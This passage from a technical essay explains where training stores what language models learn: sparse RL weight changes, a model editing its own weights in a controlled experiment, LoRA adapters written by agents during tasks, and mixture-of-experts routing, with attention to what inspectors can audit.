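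*The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted the changes with a method designed for the BF16 number format and still found a large difference between the two training methods, with 36 to 92% of parameters unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. But the size of each update depends on the learning rate, and reinforcement learning becomes unstable if the rate is too high, so part of the difference may come from smaller updates rather than the kind of lesson. Someone comparing two released models will find most of the parameters identical, but training may have computed updates for those parameters too.

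*Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the number of changed weights also grows as training continues. It found most changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly across layers.

Different training runs also tend to change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* reports that the changes in two models trained by reinforcement learning are nearly orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is close to zero. These findings are compatible because changes to the same weights can still be orthogonal. For example, (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) change the same two weights, but their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. Knowing which weights changed is therefore not enough to tell two lessons apart.

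### Locating a behaviour and changing it

Destroying a small group of weights can test how much depends on them. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) wrote random noise over eight rows of one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters. The intact model scored 69.8% on a set of easy problems. It scored 70.8% when the noise had 20 times the matrix's normal spread, 66.7% at 60 times, and 0% at 200 times.

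The researchers then asked the intact model to repair the damaged copy. It could read and edit the copy's weights, but its only information about the damage was that some values were corrupt. It found that the largest weight was 1,397 times the typical one in the damaged matrix and at most 162 times in the others it checked, so it capped the extreme values in the damaged matrix. It also capped values in 19 other matrices unnecessarily. The copy's accuracy on new maths problems rose from 0 to 33.0%. When the researchers applied only the cap on the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, close to the intact model's 58.5%.

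The copy had failed because a few enormous numbers swamped everything else, and capping them was enough to get it working again. The capped rows bore no resemblance to the original ones, so the copy was solving almost as many problems without the original contents of 139,264 weights as with them. Distributed storage would produce this kind of redundancy, at least for mathematics. The researchers did not test whether the lost weights had held some rarer knowledge.

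Unlike artificial damage, a learned fact or habit may not have a single location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layers where a standard tracing method located a fact did not predict which layers were best to edit.

Fan and colleagues ran into a similar problem when the 27B model edited its own intact weights. Its accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8% in these sessions. In a practice run with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, 80.5% of its answers reached the limit before they were finished, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it had trouble stopping.

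It then compared its internal states during finished and unfinished answers. They differed most in the late layers, but most of its edits there made the results worse. A small edit to layer 8, where the difference was much weaker, did better in all three of the model's tests:

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

Here u is the direction from the average state in 20 finished answers to the average state in 20 unfinished ones. The edit reduces the layer's output in that direction by 5%. It is a single v kᵀ term, so it can alter nearly every weight in the matrix even though it has the lowest possible rank. It raised accuracy on the 490 problems by 1.1 points, which was barely statistically significant. In a later session, an edit to the model's last layer gave a gain of 4.0 points, so early layers weren't always the better choice.

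The gain of 6.6 points came from another session, in which the model changed one setting instead of using a direction. It added 0.5 to the time-step bias in all 48 of its linear-attention layers. Each of these layers keeps an associative memory of the text so far. According to the model, the change makes this memory fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that hit the 16,384-token limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. That drop is about as large as the gain in accuracy, so a higher limit might have achieved some of the same improvement.

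The researchers blocked all gradient-based training during the sessions. They chose the 490 problems and the statistical test in advance, and had the edited and unedited models answer each problem eight times with the same random seeds. In the session with the largest gain, 439 answers were right only with the edit and 182 were right only without it. The researchers did not compare the edits with random edits of the same size. The model could try several edits in a session and keep the best, so the gain may come more from trial and error than from the model's diagnosis.

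The best edit takes one line to describe, although it acts in 48 layers. It improved a general habit in a model that could already solve the problems when it finished. The experiment did not try to add a new skill or the details of one booking, either of which might need a much larger change. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own fine-tuning examples, and ordinary training on those examples changes its weights.

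### Training again and again

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random sequences, which a model can predict only by memorising them, and found that the models could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 4 billion parameters could hold about 1.8 gigabytes, and an adapter would hold much less. The estimate comes from networks trained from scratch, so a developer can't use it to work out how much a finished model can add before it starts to lose something else.

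Repeated training can ruin a model for other reasons. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a method for moving the content of written notes into a model's weights. An agent based on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, answers questions by searching the web, and a language model summarises the agent's attempts as notes. The agent then acts as teacher with the notes in its context, and a copy without the notes learns to make the same choices. That copy starts the next round, with new attempts and new notes.

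Notes about individual attempts helped in the first round, but in later rounds the agent fell below its starting score. Of these notes, 93.9% contained details specific to one question or one named thing. Notes that stated general principles worked better in later rounds, and all the results below use them. Scores are percentages of correct answers on WebWalkerQA, a test of web research on which the untrained model scored 16.6%.

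| Who wrote the notes | Notes the teacher saw | Whose attempts the copy learned from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Same notes throughout | Teacher's | 21.0 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen | Chosen at each step | Teacher's | 29.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Same notes throughout | Teacher's | 25.9 | 31.0 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Same notes throughout | Its own | 29.0 | 22.5 | 19.9 |
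| DeepSeek-V4 | Chosen at each step | Teacher's | 30.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Chosen at each step | Its own | 35.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |

The same network stayed stable for three rounds when the teacher received notes chosen for each step, so lack of capacity cannot explain the collapses. Chen and colleagues attribute them to the timing of the advice. A teacher that always receives the same notes has advice about finishing before it has searched for anything. After three rounds of this, the agent answered without using any tool in 63.8% of cases, compared with none when the notes were chosen for each step. This looks like interference, with a lesson about the last step controlling behaviour at the first.

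When the copy learned from its own attempts, it reached 35.0% in the first round, the best first-round result in the table, and then slowly declined. The teacher could correct single steps in those attempts but could not demonstrate a good attempt from start to finish. After one update, the attempts averaged 21.9 turns, up from 2.5 in the original model.

Even the most successful recipe gained little after the first round, adding 14.0 points in that round and 2.5 in the next two combined. The agent answered each question on this test only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The experiments stopped after three rounds and covered only web research with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

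Training also damaged the agent's ability to use notes, which is a second cause of the collapse in the table's first row. After round two, the agent scored 18.7% without notes and only 9.0% with them. The agent with notes was the teacher for round three, and the copy that learned from it scored 8.5%. When the notes changed with each step, the agent still scored higher with notes (31.3%) than without them (28.5%) after round two, and its next copy scored 30.0%.

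## Adapters as a separate place to write experience

Training a model's own weights mixes new lessons with what the model already knows. A developer can avoid this by freezing those weights and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. The adapter can stay in its own file, so the developer can attach, remove or replace it. Several research systems now write experience or documents into adapters, and one agent does so during a task.

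### The low-rank formula

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the most common way to build an adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021), and *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) gives the form in general use:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is one of the model's original matrices and stays frozen during training, which changes only two thin matrices, B and A. If W is m × n, then B is m × r and A is r × n. The developer chooses the rank r and the constant α, which sets how strongly the adapter acts.

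A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A have 32,768 numbers each, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many. Their product still has 16.8 million entries and can alter every weight in the matrix, though not each one independently. Like the ticket agent's associative memory, the product is a sum of v kᵀ terms, with the eight columns of B as values and the eight rows of A as keys. The resulting change can be dense but is low-rank, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found sparse but nearly full-rank changes after ordinary reinforcement learning.

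Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, as *SwitchLoRA* (2024) describes. BA is then zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

After training, the developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the model. If it is separate, each adapted layer adds the adapter's contribution to its original output, so leaving out that contribution restores the base model. To merge it, the developer calculates W′ once and stores it in place of W. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but the change is no longer stored in a separate file. Anyone who still has B and A can recover W by subtracting their product from W′, but W′ alone isn't enough to tell which part came from the adapter.

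When an adapter is merged into a model, rounding can erase some of the adapter's changes. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PEAM*, merged an adapter for a Minecraft agent into a model with 4-bit weights. About 37% of the small changes, those below 0.005, were lost, while none were lost with 16-bit weights. Someone inspecting the separate adapter would therefore see changes that the merged model doesn't have.

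### Why the factors have no fixed meaning

An inspector might hope to read a rank-8 adapter as eight lessons, one per term. But many different pairs of factors give the same product. For any invertible r × r matrix M:

BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

The two sides are equal because M and M⁻¹ cancel. At rank 1, for example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A has no effect on the model.

At higher ranks, M can also mix the terms. Suppose a rank-2 adapter receives two inputs and adjusts the scores of "Quick buy" and "Choose seat". In one version of the factors, the first term adds the first input to the "Quick buy" score, and the second term adds the second input to the "Choose seat" score. In another version, the first term adds half the sum of the inputs to both scores, and the second term adds half their difference to "Quick buy" and subtracts it from "Choose seat". With inputs of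 3 and 1, both versions add 3 to "Quick buy" and 1 to "Choose seat", but the second version gets there by computing 2 + 1 and 2 − 1. No test of the model's behaviour could distinguish the two versions, even though the first looks like separate rules for two buttons and the second looks like a general boost plus a preference.

The inspector therefore has to study the product. Some properties of the factors don't depend on M. The rows of A together determine which input directions the adapter can respond to, and the columns of B determine which output directions it can change. Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, also rewrites any product as terms in order of strength, with keys at right angles to one another. Everyone who applies it gets the same terms, apart from their signs, unless two terms are equally strong.

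Even these terms don't always correspond to individual lessons. The ticket agent's lessons about sites A and B both ended up in a single term, the weights (0.4, −0.8).

### An agent that trains its adapter during a task

*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called TMEM, based on the openly available models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. TMEM starts each task with an adapter that initially has no effect, and its context fills with conversation or search results as it works. When the context reaches a limit of 4,096 to 12,288 tokens, depending on the task, the software prompts the model to write question-and-answer pairs about its contents. In one example, a user had mentioned selling goods at several markets. The pairs included a question about the income from homemade jam, with the answer $225, and similar questions with the answers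 $150 and $120.

The software then trains the adapter on the pairs by supervised fine-tuning, making five passes over them. It clears the context, and the agent continues with the same base model and the changed adapter. In the notation used earlier, the policy changes from π_θ to π_θ₊Δ, where Δ is the adapter's effect on the weights. Each later round starts from the previous round's adapter. At the end of the market example, the agent had to give the user's total earnings and correctly answered $495.

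The prompt that Ren and colleagues print for the two conversation tests includes the question the agent will have to answer. The agent therefore knows what to look for when it chooses what to store, unlike an assistant in ordinary use. In the formal description, the summary-based agent that TMEM is compared with also sees the question, so including it doesn't necessarily favour TMEM. The prompt also contains the pairs the agent wrote in earlier rounds, so they remain available as text while it writes new ones.

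Each round allows only a few training steps. Twenty pairs in batches of up to 16 take two steps per pass, so five passes make ten steps. To avoid using those steps to find useful directions, TMEM fixes A in advance and trains only B. It applies singular value decomposition to the original matrix W, takes the six input directions to which W responds most strongly, scales each by the strength of that response and uses them as the rows of A. Because A is fixed and its rows are independent, only one B gives any particular product, so an inspector could meaningfully compare B from one round to the next.

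Ren and colleagues prove that these directions can capture the ideal weight change at least as well as random ones do on average. However, they assume that the ideal change lies along W's strongest directions at least as much as chance would predict, which is most of what they set out to prove. On one of their tests, 25.54% of answers were exactly correct with the chosen directions and 22.33% with random ones. They used the same learning rate for both, but the scaling makes training steps larger along W's strongest directions, so part of the gain may come from the larger steps.

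Reinforcement learning can improve the pairs the agent writes. Ren and colleagues ran the agent through many tasks, rewarded correct final answers and used GRPO to update the base weights. The update treats writing the pairs as an action, so the model becomes more likely to write pairs that lead to a useful adapter and then to a correct answer. The gradient is not propagated back through the brief training steps that produced the adapter's values.

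After 200 such updates, TMEM's score on a test of long conversations rose by 4.92 points. With the same procedure, agents that used summaries gained 3.26 points and agents that used retrieval gained 3.34. The experiment doesn't show how much of TMEM's gain came from better pairs and how much from better use of the adapter. Either way, the improvement is in the base weights, so someone who examined only the adapter would miss it.

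### TMEM compared with summaries and retrieval

Ren and colleagues tested the agents on four kinds of task. LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S contain questions about details of long conversations. Multi-objective search combines four or eight questions into one task. CL-Bench requires a model to apply knowledge or rules that it has just received. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B before reinforcement learning. CL-Bench scores are percentages of tasks passed. The others are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100.

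| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | Search, 4 questions | Search, 8 questions | CL-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.33 | 5.30 | 18.26 | 18.22 | 30.45 |
| Summary | 20.74 | 36.45 | 24.35 | 22.18 | 26.99 |
| Retrieval | 25.66 | 29.22 | 24.82 | 22.65 | 26.99 |
| TMEM | 25.72 | 41.24 | 26.74 | 24.51 | 32.87 |

TMEM's clearest advantage is on LongMemEval-S, where its lead over the best alternative grew from 4.79 points with Qwen3-4B to 10.21 with Qwen3-8B. On LoCoMo, Qwen3-4B's F1 score was no better with TMEM than with retrieval, although it gave exactly correct answers more often (15.40% against 11.33%). The gains on search were about two points.

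The CL-Bench result is weaker than it looks. It covers only the 289 tasks that a larger model had solved at least in part, and TMEM passed about seven more of them than the agent without memory. On all 1,899 tasks, TMEM passed 5.00% and the agent without memory 4.63%, again a difference of about seven tasks.

Training during the task takes time and memory. On LongMemEval-S, TMEM took 6.55 seconds per task, compared with 5.12 for summaries and 15.33 for retrieval. It needed 22.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with about 13 each for summaries and retrieval, and 78.5 for keeping the whole conversation in the context.

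Much of the adapter's performance depends on training it with question-and-answer pairs. When Ren and colleagues trained it on the raw conversation instead, its LongMemEval-S score fell from 41.24 to 10.37. Training on a summary gave 35.44. The agent writes these pairs in readable text just before the software turns them into weight changes, so a developer could save them with the date and the source text. The saved pairs would show what the agent tried to learn, but not what the adapter retained or how training on one pair affected the others.

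### How much text an adapter can reproduce

An agent sometimes needs an exact string, such as a booking reference, and a nearly correct one is useless. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how well adapters store exact text. They froze two openly available 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, and attached adapters of various ranks to one or two layers. In one test, the model had to reproduce a passage in response to a fixed prompt. The passages were up to 10,000 tokens long, and the share of tokens replaced with random ones ranged from zero to 100%. In the other, it had to give the phone number for each name in a phone book.

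The measure of success during training was the loss, which is −log p averaged over the tokens, where p is the model's probability for the correct token. Xu and colleagues found that the adapter reduced the loss by approximately:

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

Here r is the rank and ℓ is the length of the text in tokens. C, α, β and b are constants fitted to the measurements, and this α is not the α in the LoRA formula. Doubling the rank multiplies the first term by 2^α, and doubling the length divides it by 2^β.

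The formula accounted for more than 98% of the variation in every setting, but Xu and colleagues fitted and checked it on the same measurements. They also left out runs in which the loss ended at 0.69 or lower, so the formula describes adapters that are still far from reproducing their text. It doesn't predict when an adapter will get every token right.

A model can have a low average loss on a passage and still get it badly wrong when generating it. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, and the model gives 99 of them a probability of 0.99 and one a probability of 0.2. The average loss is only 0.026. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, it may still pick a wrong token in place of the one with probability 0.2. It then continues from text that contains the mistake, so the rest of the passage can go wrong too.

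Greedy decoding always chooses a correct token with a probability above 0.5, because no other token can be more likely. This corresponds to a loss below 0.69, which explains the cut-off in the fit. A correct token with a lower probability can also be chosen, for example one at 0.4 when the next most likely token is at 0.3. When the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a probability above 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the correct token is chosen. A 100-token string with a probability of 0.51 at every step would be reproduced in full about 6 times in 10³⁰ attempts.

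The failures were concentrated at a few tokens whose probability stayed below 0.5 even when the rank increased. In one set of runs, a single position in the text accounted for 28% of first errors. The failures were partly due to the training method, which kept training on tokens the model had already learned. Xu and colleagues changed it to train only on tokens still below the threshold. With random text and a rank-128 adapter, this raised the share of tokens Qwen3-8B got right from 40% to 100%. The adapter was already large enough, so a failure to recite a text doesn't show that the adapter was too small to hold it.

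An adapter can also store examples without the rule behind them. In another experiment, the model learned from 500 worked examples of the formula 3x + 5y + 7. With ordinary training at rank 16, it correctly answered every training example tested but only 41% of new ones. An auditor who tested it only on training examples could wrongly conclude that it had learned the formula.

### A separate adapter for each kind of skill

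TMEM puts all the lessons of a task into one adapter, where they can interfere with each other. PEAM, the Minecraft agent from Guo and colleagues, has separate rank-32 adapters for crafting, gathering and combat, each with about 83 million parameters. The adapters attach to Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text.

When PEAM meets a task it has no trained skill for, a larger model, GPT-4o, writes a program for it, and the game software checks whether the task succeeded. The agent saves the attempts in an episodic store. A scoring formula favours skills that the agent uses often and that work reliably in different situations. When one of these skills begins to fail significantly more often than it used to, PEAM trains the matching adapter on the saved attempts. On later tasks, a small classifier chooses the adapter, and GPT-4o takes over if the result fails the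 check.

The training combines imitation of successful programs with a preference for corrected attempts over failed ones. Guo and colleagues found that an adapter trained on the preference alone rated corrected programs above failed ones, as intended, but none of the 12 programs it wrote had the format that the game software required. When they added imitation, all 12 did. They would have missed the problem if they had checked the adapter's ratings without running its programs.

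PEAM succeeded in 23 of 33 attempts at long tasks, while Voyager, which keeps its skills as readable code, succeeded in 18. Guo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.018 from a paired test, but the exact two-sided version of that test can't give a p-value below 0.0625 for a net gain of five successes, so the improvement may be due to chance. The difference in token use is clearer. PEAM used about 4,600 tokens per task, compared with Voyager's 31,200, because it didn't have to put saved skills back into the context.

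Separate adapters also prevented forgetting between categories. After learning to gather and then to fight, an agent with one shared adapter lost 32.4% of its earlier crafting performance, and an agent that retrained all its weights lost 78.5%. PEAM lost nothing, because training its combat adapter can't alter its crafting adapter. Two crafting lessons can still interfere with each other, which the experiment did not measure.

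### Adapters produced by another network

A system can also produce an adapter without training it on the new material. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) built a hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights. It processes a document once and outputs an adapter for Gemma-2-2b, a small language model. Gemma can then answer questions about the document without having it in context.

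The researchers trained the hypernetwork on about 3.2 million texts with questions about them, using the same teacher-and-copy arrangement as Chen and colleagues. The teacher was Gemma with the text in its context, and the copy was Gemma with an adapter from the hypernetwork instead. The trained hypernetwork can produce an adapter for any new document.

For a long document, the hypernetwork processes each chunk of text independently and produces a rank-8 adapter for it. It then joins the adapters along the rank, which adds up their products:

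BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K

With K chunks, the combined adapter has rank 8K, and each chunk's contribution is unusually easy to trace. Deleting a chunk's columns from B and its rows from A removes exactly that chunk's contribution. This is not possible in TMEM, because each round of training depends on the adapter left by earlier rounds. An auditor with the hypernetwork could also reprocess a suspected source document and check whether the resulting adapter matched, apart from small rounding differences.

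On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, the method produced an adapter in less than a second, and the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context. Conventional training on generated questions took more than 100 seconds and gave a lower score. On three tests with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, the adapted model reached about 86%, 53% and 48% of the score it got with the text in its context. A system that discarded such documents after producing the adapter could therefore lose much of what they contained.

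The adapters also interfered with unrelated knowledge. Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork a single sentence telling the model that it was a useful assistant, then asked the model SQuAD questions without their passages. The model scored 0.096 with the resulting adapter and 0.201 with the sentence in its context instead. They suggest that the hypernetwork had learned to treat every question as being about the document, because its training included no unrelated questions.

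### What an inspector gains from a separate file

If the base weights stayed frozen while the adapter was trained, everything the model learned during that training is in B and A, and the inspector knows which layers they affect. Running the model on the same inputs with and without the adapter shows what the adapter changes on those inputs. If the agent misbehaves, the developer can detach the adapter or restore an earlier copy, which is much easier than reversing a change spread through the original weights.

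The inspector still has to choose which inputs to try. An adapter trained on ticket bookings might also change how the agent handles refunds, and nothing in the file indicates that the refund page needs testing. The inspector also can't tell from the numbers what kind of thing the adapter stores. Charakorn and colleagues produced adapters from another model's processing of photographs and attached them to Gemma, which accepts only text. With these adapters, Gemma chose the correct subject of a photograph from ten options 75% of the time.

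Ding and colleagues ask six questions about anything an agent stores: what permits it to influence an action, where it applies, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether anyone can undo its effects, and whether it serves as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. A separate adapter helps most with undoing effects, and PEAM's categories limit where each adapter applies. A LoRA adapter's two matrices don't record where their contents came from. Some researchers add expiry dates to an adapter's entries or train adapters that make a model describe what it has learned, but plain LoRA includes neither.

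Guo and colleagues acknowledge that agents like theirs may be harder to inspect than agents with memories outside the model. They recommend a clear log of which experiences went into the weights. PEAM's episodic store already contains the attempts that such a log would refer to, and TMEM's pairs could serve the same purpose if the developer saved them. The developer has to keep this log during training.

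## Routing probabilities in mixture-of-experts models

PEAM used a small classifier to choose one of three adapters for each task. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router makes a similar choice inside the network, for every token and in every layer that has experts. The router learns during training, so an agent's experience can change it, and it produces a list of probabilities that a developer can read. The list looks like a row of AntNet's routing table, but the router computes a new one for each token.

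### One layer, step by step

In an ordinary Transformer, each layer sends every token through the same feed-forward network. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the experts take that network's place. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe the standard router as a single matrix, W_r, with one row per expert. The router multiplies each row by x, the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network, and gets one score per expert, called a logit:

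s = W_r x

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The layer then runs the k experts with the highest probabilities, multiplies each one's output Eᵢ(x) by a weight gᵢ, and adds the results:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

Some models use pᵢ as the weight, and others rescale the chosen probabilities to add up to 1. The router always takes the top k experts, so chance plays no part in the choice, unlike in AntNet, where an ant picks its next hop at random. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and runs eight experts per layer for each token, so it uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters at a time.

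Suppose a layer has four experts, and training then adds 0.2 to the second one's score:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Score after | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability after | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The effect of this small change depends on k. If k is 1, the token now goes to expert 2 instead of expert 1, so a different network processes it even though no expert has changed. If k is 2, the same two experts run and their rescaled weights only move from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.48 and 0.52, so the computation may hardly change.

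### A changed route with an unchanged router

The score depends on both W_r and x, so a change in either can alter the route. Let x be (1, 0.9), and let the router's four rows be (2, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0). These give the original scores of 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and 0. If training changes the second row to (1.2, 1), expert 2 scores 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. If training instead changes an earlier layer so that x becomes (1, 1.1), expert 2 scores 1 + 1.1 = 2.1 and the other scores stay the same. Both changes produce the same probabilities, but the router stores only the first.

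The router's input can change without any training. *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (2026) compares two runs of a model with the same weights, where only one run has a worked demonstration in its context. The same token can go to different experts in the two runs. A saved note about the "Quick buy" button could therefore send the ticket agent's tokens to different experts even though the agent's weights had not changed.

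A developer who has both versions of a model can test whether routing changed because of the router's weights or its inputs by giving the old router the new inputs, and the new router the old inputs. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) applies this test to merged models, which combine the weights of several models into one. Across six settings, merging changed 26.5 to 54.3% of the expert sets. Of those, 77.7 to 96.9% also changed when the researchers replaced only the router's input, but not when they replaced only its weights. The reverse was true of at most 1.8%. These proportions may not carry over to fine-tuning on an agent's experience. Still, new routes after training are not enough to show that the router learned them.

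### How training changes a router

During training, the router learns from the same loss as the rest of the network. *Router Drift Control* (2026) works out the update for a model that rescales the chosen weights. For one token, the gradient for the router's matrix is r xᵀ, the same form as the associative memory's updates, with r as the error signal. The entry of r for a chosen expert j is:

rⱼ = gⱼ (aⱼ − Σ gₑ aₑ)

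Here aⱼ measures how much expert j's output raises the loss, and the sum is the weighted average of aⱼ over the chosen experts. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the scores of experts whose aⱼ is below this average and lowers the scores of those above it. For an expert that did not run, rⱼ is zero.

In the example above, the layer never computed expert 3's output, so the training signal can't reflect whether expert 3 would have given the best answer. Yoon and colleagues call this gap the counterfactual blind spot. Developers usually add a load-balancing term to the loss, which spreads tokens across the experts so that all of them are used. This can lead the router to try neglected experts, but the term depends only on the router's probabilities and the number of tokens each expert receives, not on which expert would have handled a particular token better. Some of what a router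 learns therefore serves to distribute work and is unrelated to the content of the task.

### Testing the routes that the router rejected

Yoon and colleagues measured how much the blind spot harms the model's predictions. For each of 100 difficult maths problems, they kept one solution by Qwen3-30B-A3B that reached the right answer. At each token, they took the 32 experts that the router scored highest in the final layer, added random noise to the scores, and picked the top eight. They repeated this to get 32 alternative routes, each requiring as much computation as the original. They then ran the model with each route and recorded the probability it gave to the next token in the solution.

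For 78.7% of tokens, the alternative routes gave the correct token an average probability above 0.9, so the choice of route hardly mattered. The researchers called a token "fragile" if this average was 0.5 or lower, and 6.9% of tokens were fragile. On these tokens, the router's own route gave the correct token an average probability of 40.2%, and the best of the 33 routes gave it 60.6%. The router's route was the best only 0.8% of the time. The researchers found similar gaps in earlier layers and in three other models.

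The gap of 20.4 points overstates what a better router could gain. The researchers picked the best of 33 routes already knowing the correct token, and the best of 33 will look good even if the routes differ only by luck. It is fairer to compare the router's choice with a random route, which would be the best of 33 about 3% of the time and among the best ten about 30% of the time. The router's choice was among the best ten for 36.7% of fragile tokens. It was usually middling and seldom the best, and the router's scores were a weak guide to which experts would help.

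The researchers then tested whether training the router alone could improve the choice. Their method, Expert Preference Optimization, changes only the router in the final layer, which has less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. It uses about 2,200 correct solutions and trains only on tokens to which the model gives a probability below about 0.9. For each of these tokens, it samples alternative routes, runs them, and compares the best one, r⁺, with the router's current choice, r⁻. If r⁺ gives the correct token a higher probability, training makes r⁺ more likely relative to r⁻. A route's log-probability is the sum of those of its experts, so any experts that the two routes share cancel out:

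log π(r⁺) − log π(r⁻) = Σ s (experts only in r⁺) − Σ s (experts only in r⁻)

Training raises the scores of experts that appear only in the better of two routes and lowers the scores of those that appear only in the worse one. The adjustment is larger for tokens where the better route helps more. After training, the model picks its highest-scoring experts as usual, without trying alternative routes.

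Yoon and colleagues tested the result on 60 problems from AIME and 30 from HMMT, two American mathematics competitions. They generated 160 answers per problem and calculated pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is right. For both Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, the trained router did slightly better at most values of K, and the difference exceeded the margin of error over part of the range of K. That margin accounts only for randomness in the generated answers, so it doesn't show that the gain would hold on other problems. Yoon and colleagues present the gain as proof that rerouting can help, not as a practical improvement.

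The routes also changed little. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the original solutions, the new router picked the best of 33 routes for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6% but still below chance. Still, the experiment shows that a router can learn something useful while every expert stays fixed. Someone comparing the two models would find everything the new one had learned in one small matrix, but would not find the 2,200 solutions it learned from.

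### Where fine-tuning puts a lesson

Ordinary fine-tuning can change the router and the experts together. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, trained models on maths problems and other tasks, then measured both changes by comparing each model's routing probabilities and layer outputs with the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the routing considerably, and so did DenseMixer, a method that sends training signals to every expert's score, even if that expert wasn't chosen.

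ExpertCondenser, a method developed by He and colleagues, left the routing probabilities almost unchanged but altered the layers' outputs more than the other methods did. It keeps two experts in each layer active for every token, and the router sets only their weights. To choose the remaining experts, it adds an adjustable bias to each one's score. On seven sets of arithmetic problems, the method raised the average score of OLMoE, a small open model, to 70.2%, compared with 65.2% for supervised fine-tuning. He and colleagues conclude that their method stores the new skill mainly in the experts.

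He et al. plot the shifts in routing probabilities without giving numerical values, and they don't separate changes in the router's weights from changes in its input. Similar probabilities also don't guarantee that the same experts ran, because the biases and the two permanent experts affect the selection. Still, an auditor who looked only at routing probabilities could miss most of what a model had learned through ExpertCondenser.

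The effect of training also varies between layers. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) took OLMoE, which had been trained mostly on English, and trained it further on 35 billion tokens in seven languages. In the early and middle layers, the languages continued to share experts, although the researchers had expected experts to divide up by language, and routing for the non-English languages became more spread out. Clear differences between languages grew mainly in the last layers. *SAME* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that learned a series of tasks involving images and text, where routing shifted less in early layers than in deep ones.

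Khandelwal and colleagues then used the routing to decide which experts to train. For each new language, such as Marathi, they took a related language the model had already learned, such as Hindi, and found the experts in the last two layers that were most specific to that related language. They trained only these experts and those layers' routers, and tested whether the model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

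| What they trained | Average score for six new languages (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 76.9 |
| Randomly chosen experts | 73.8 |
| Experts specific to the related language | 78.7 |
| Those experts and five per layer that all languages use | 83.6 |
| All experts in the last two layers | 84.6 |
| The whole model | 89.7 |

Routing records were a useful guide to which experts to train, since training the same number of randomly chosen experts helped less. But training the experts that every language used helped more than training the language-specific ones. Every partial method also changed the routers, so the scores don't show how much each model learned through new routes and how much through new expert weights.

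### An explicit memory of past routes

A developer can also improve routing without changing any weights. In *Routing by Analogy*, Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) built kNN-MoE, which keeps the trained router and adds a store of earlier cases for each layer. To fill the stores, they run the model on reference questions with known answers. At each token, they calculate how the experts' scores should change to make the correct next token more likely, and adjust the scores one step in that direction. They save the router's input as a key and the adjusted scores as its value.

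When the model answers a new question, each router looks up the stored key closest to its current input. It then mixes its own scores with the stored ones:

s_final = (1 − λ) s_router + λ s_memory

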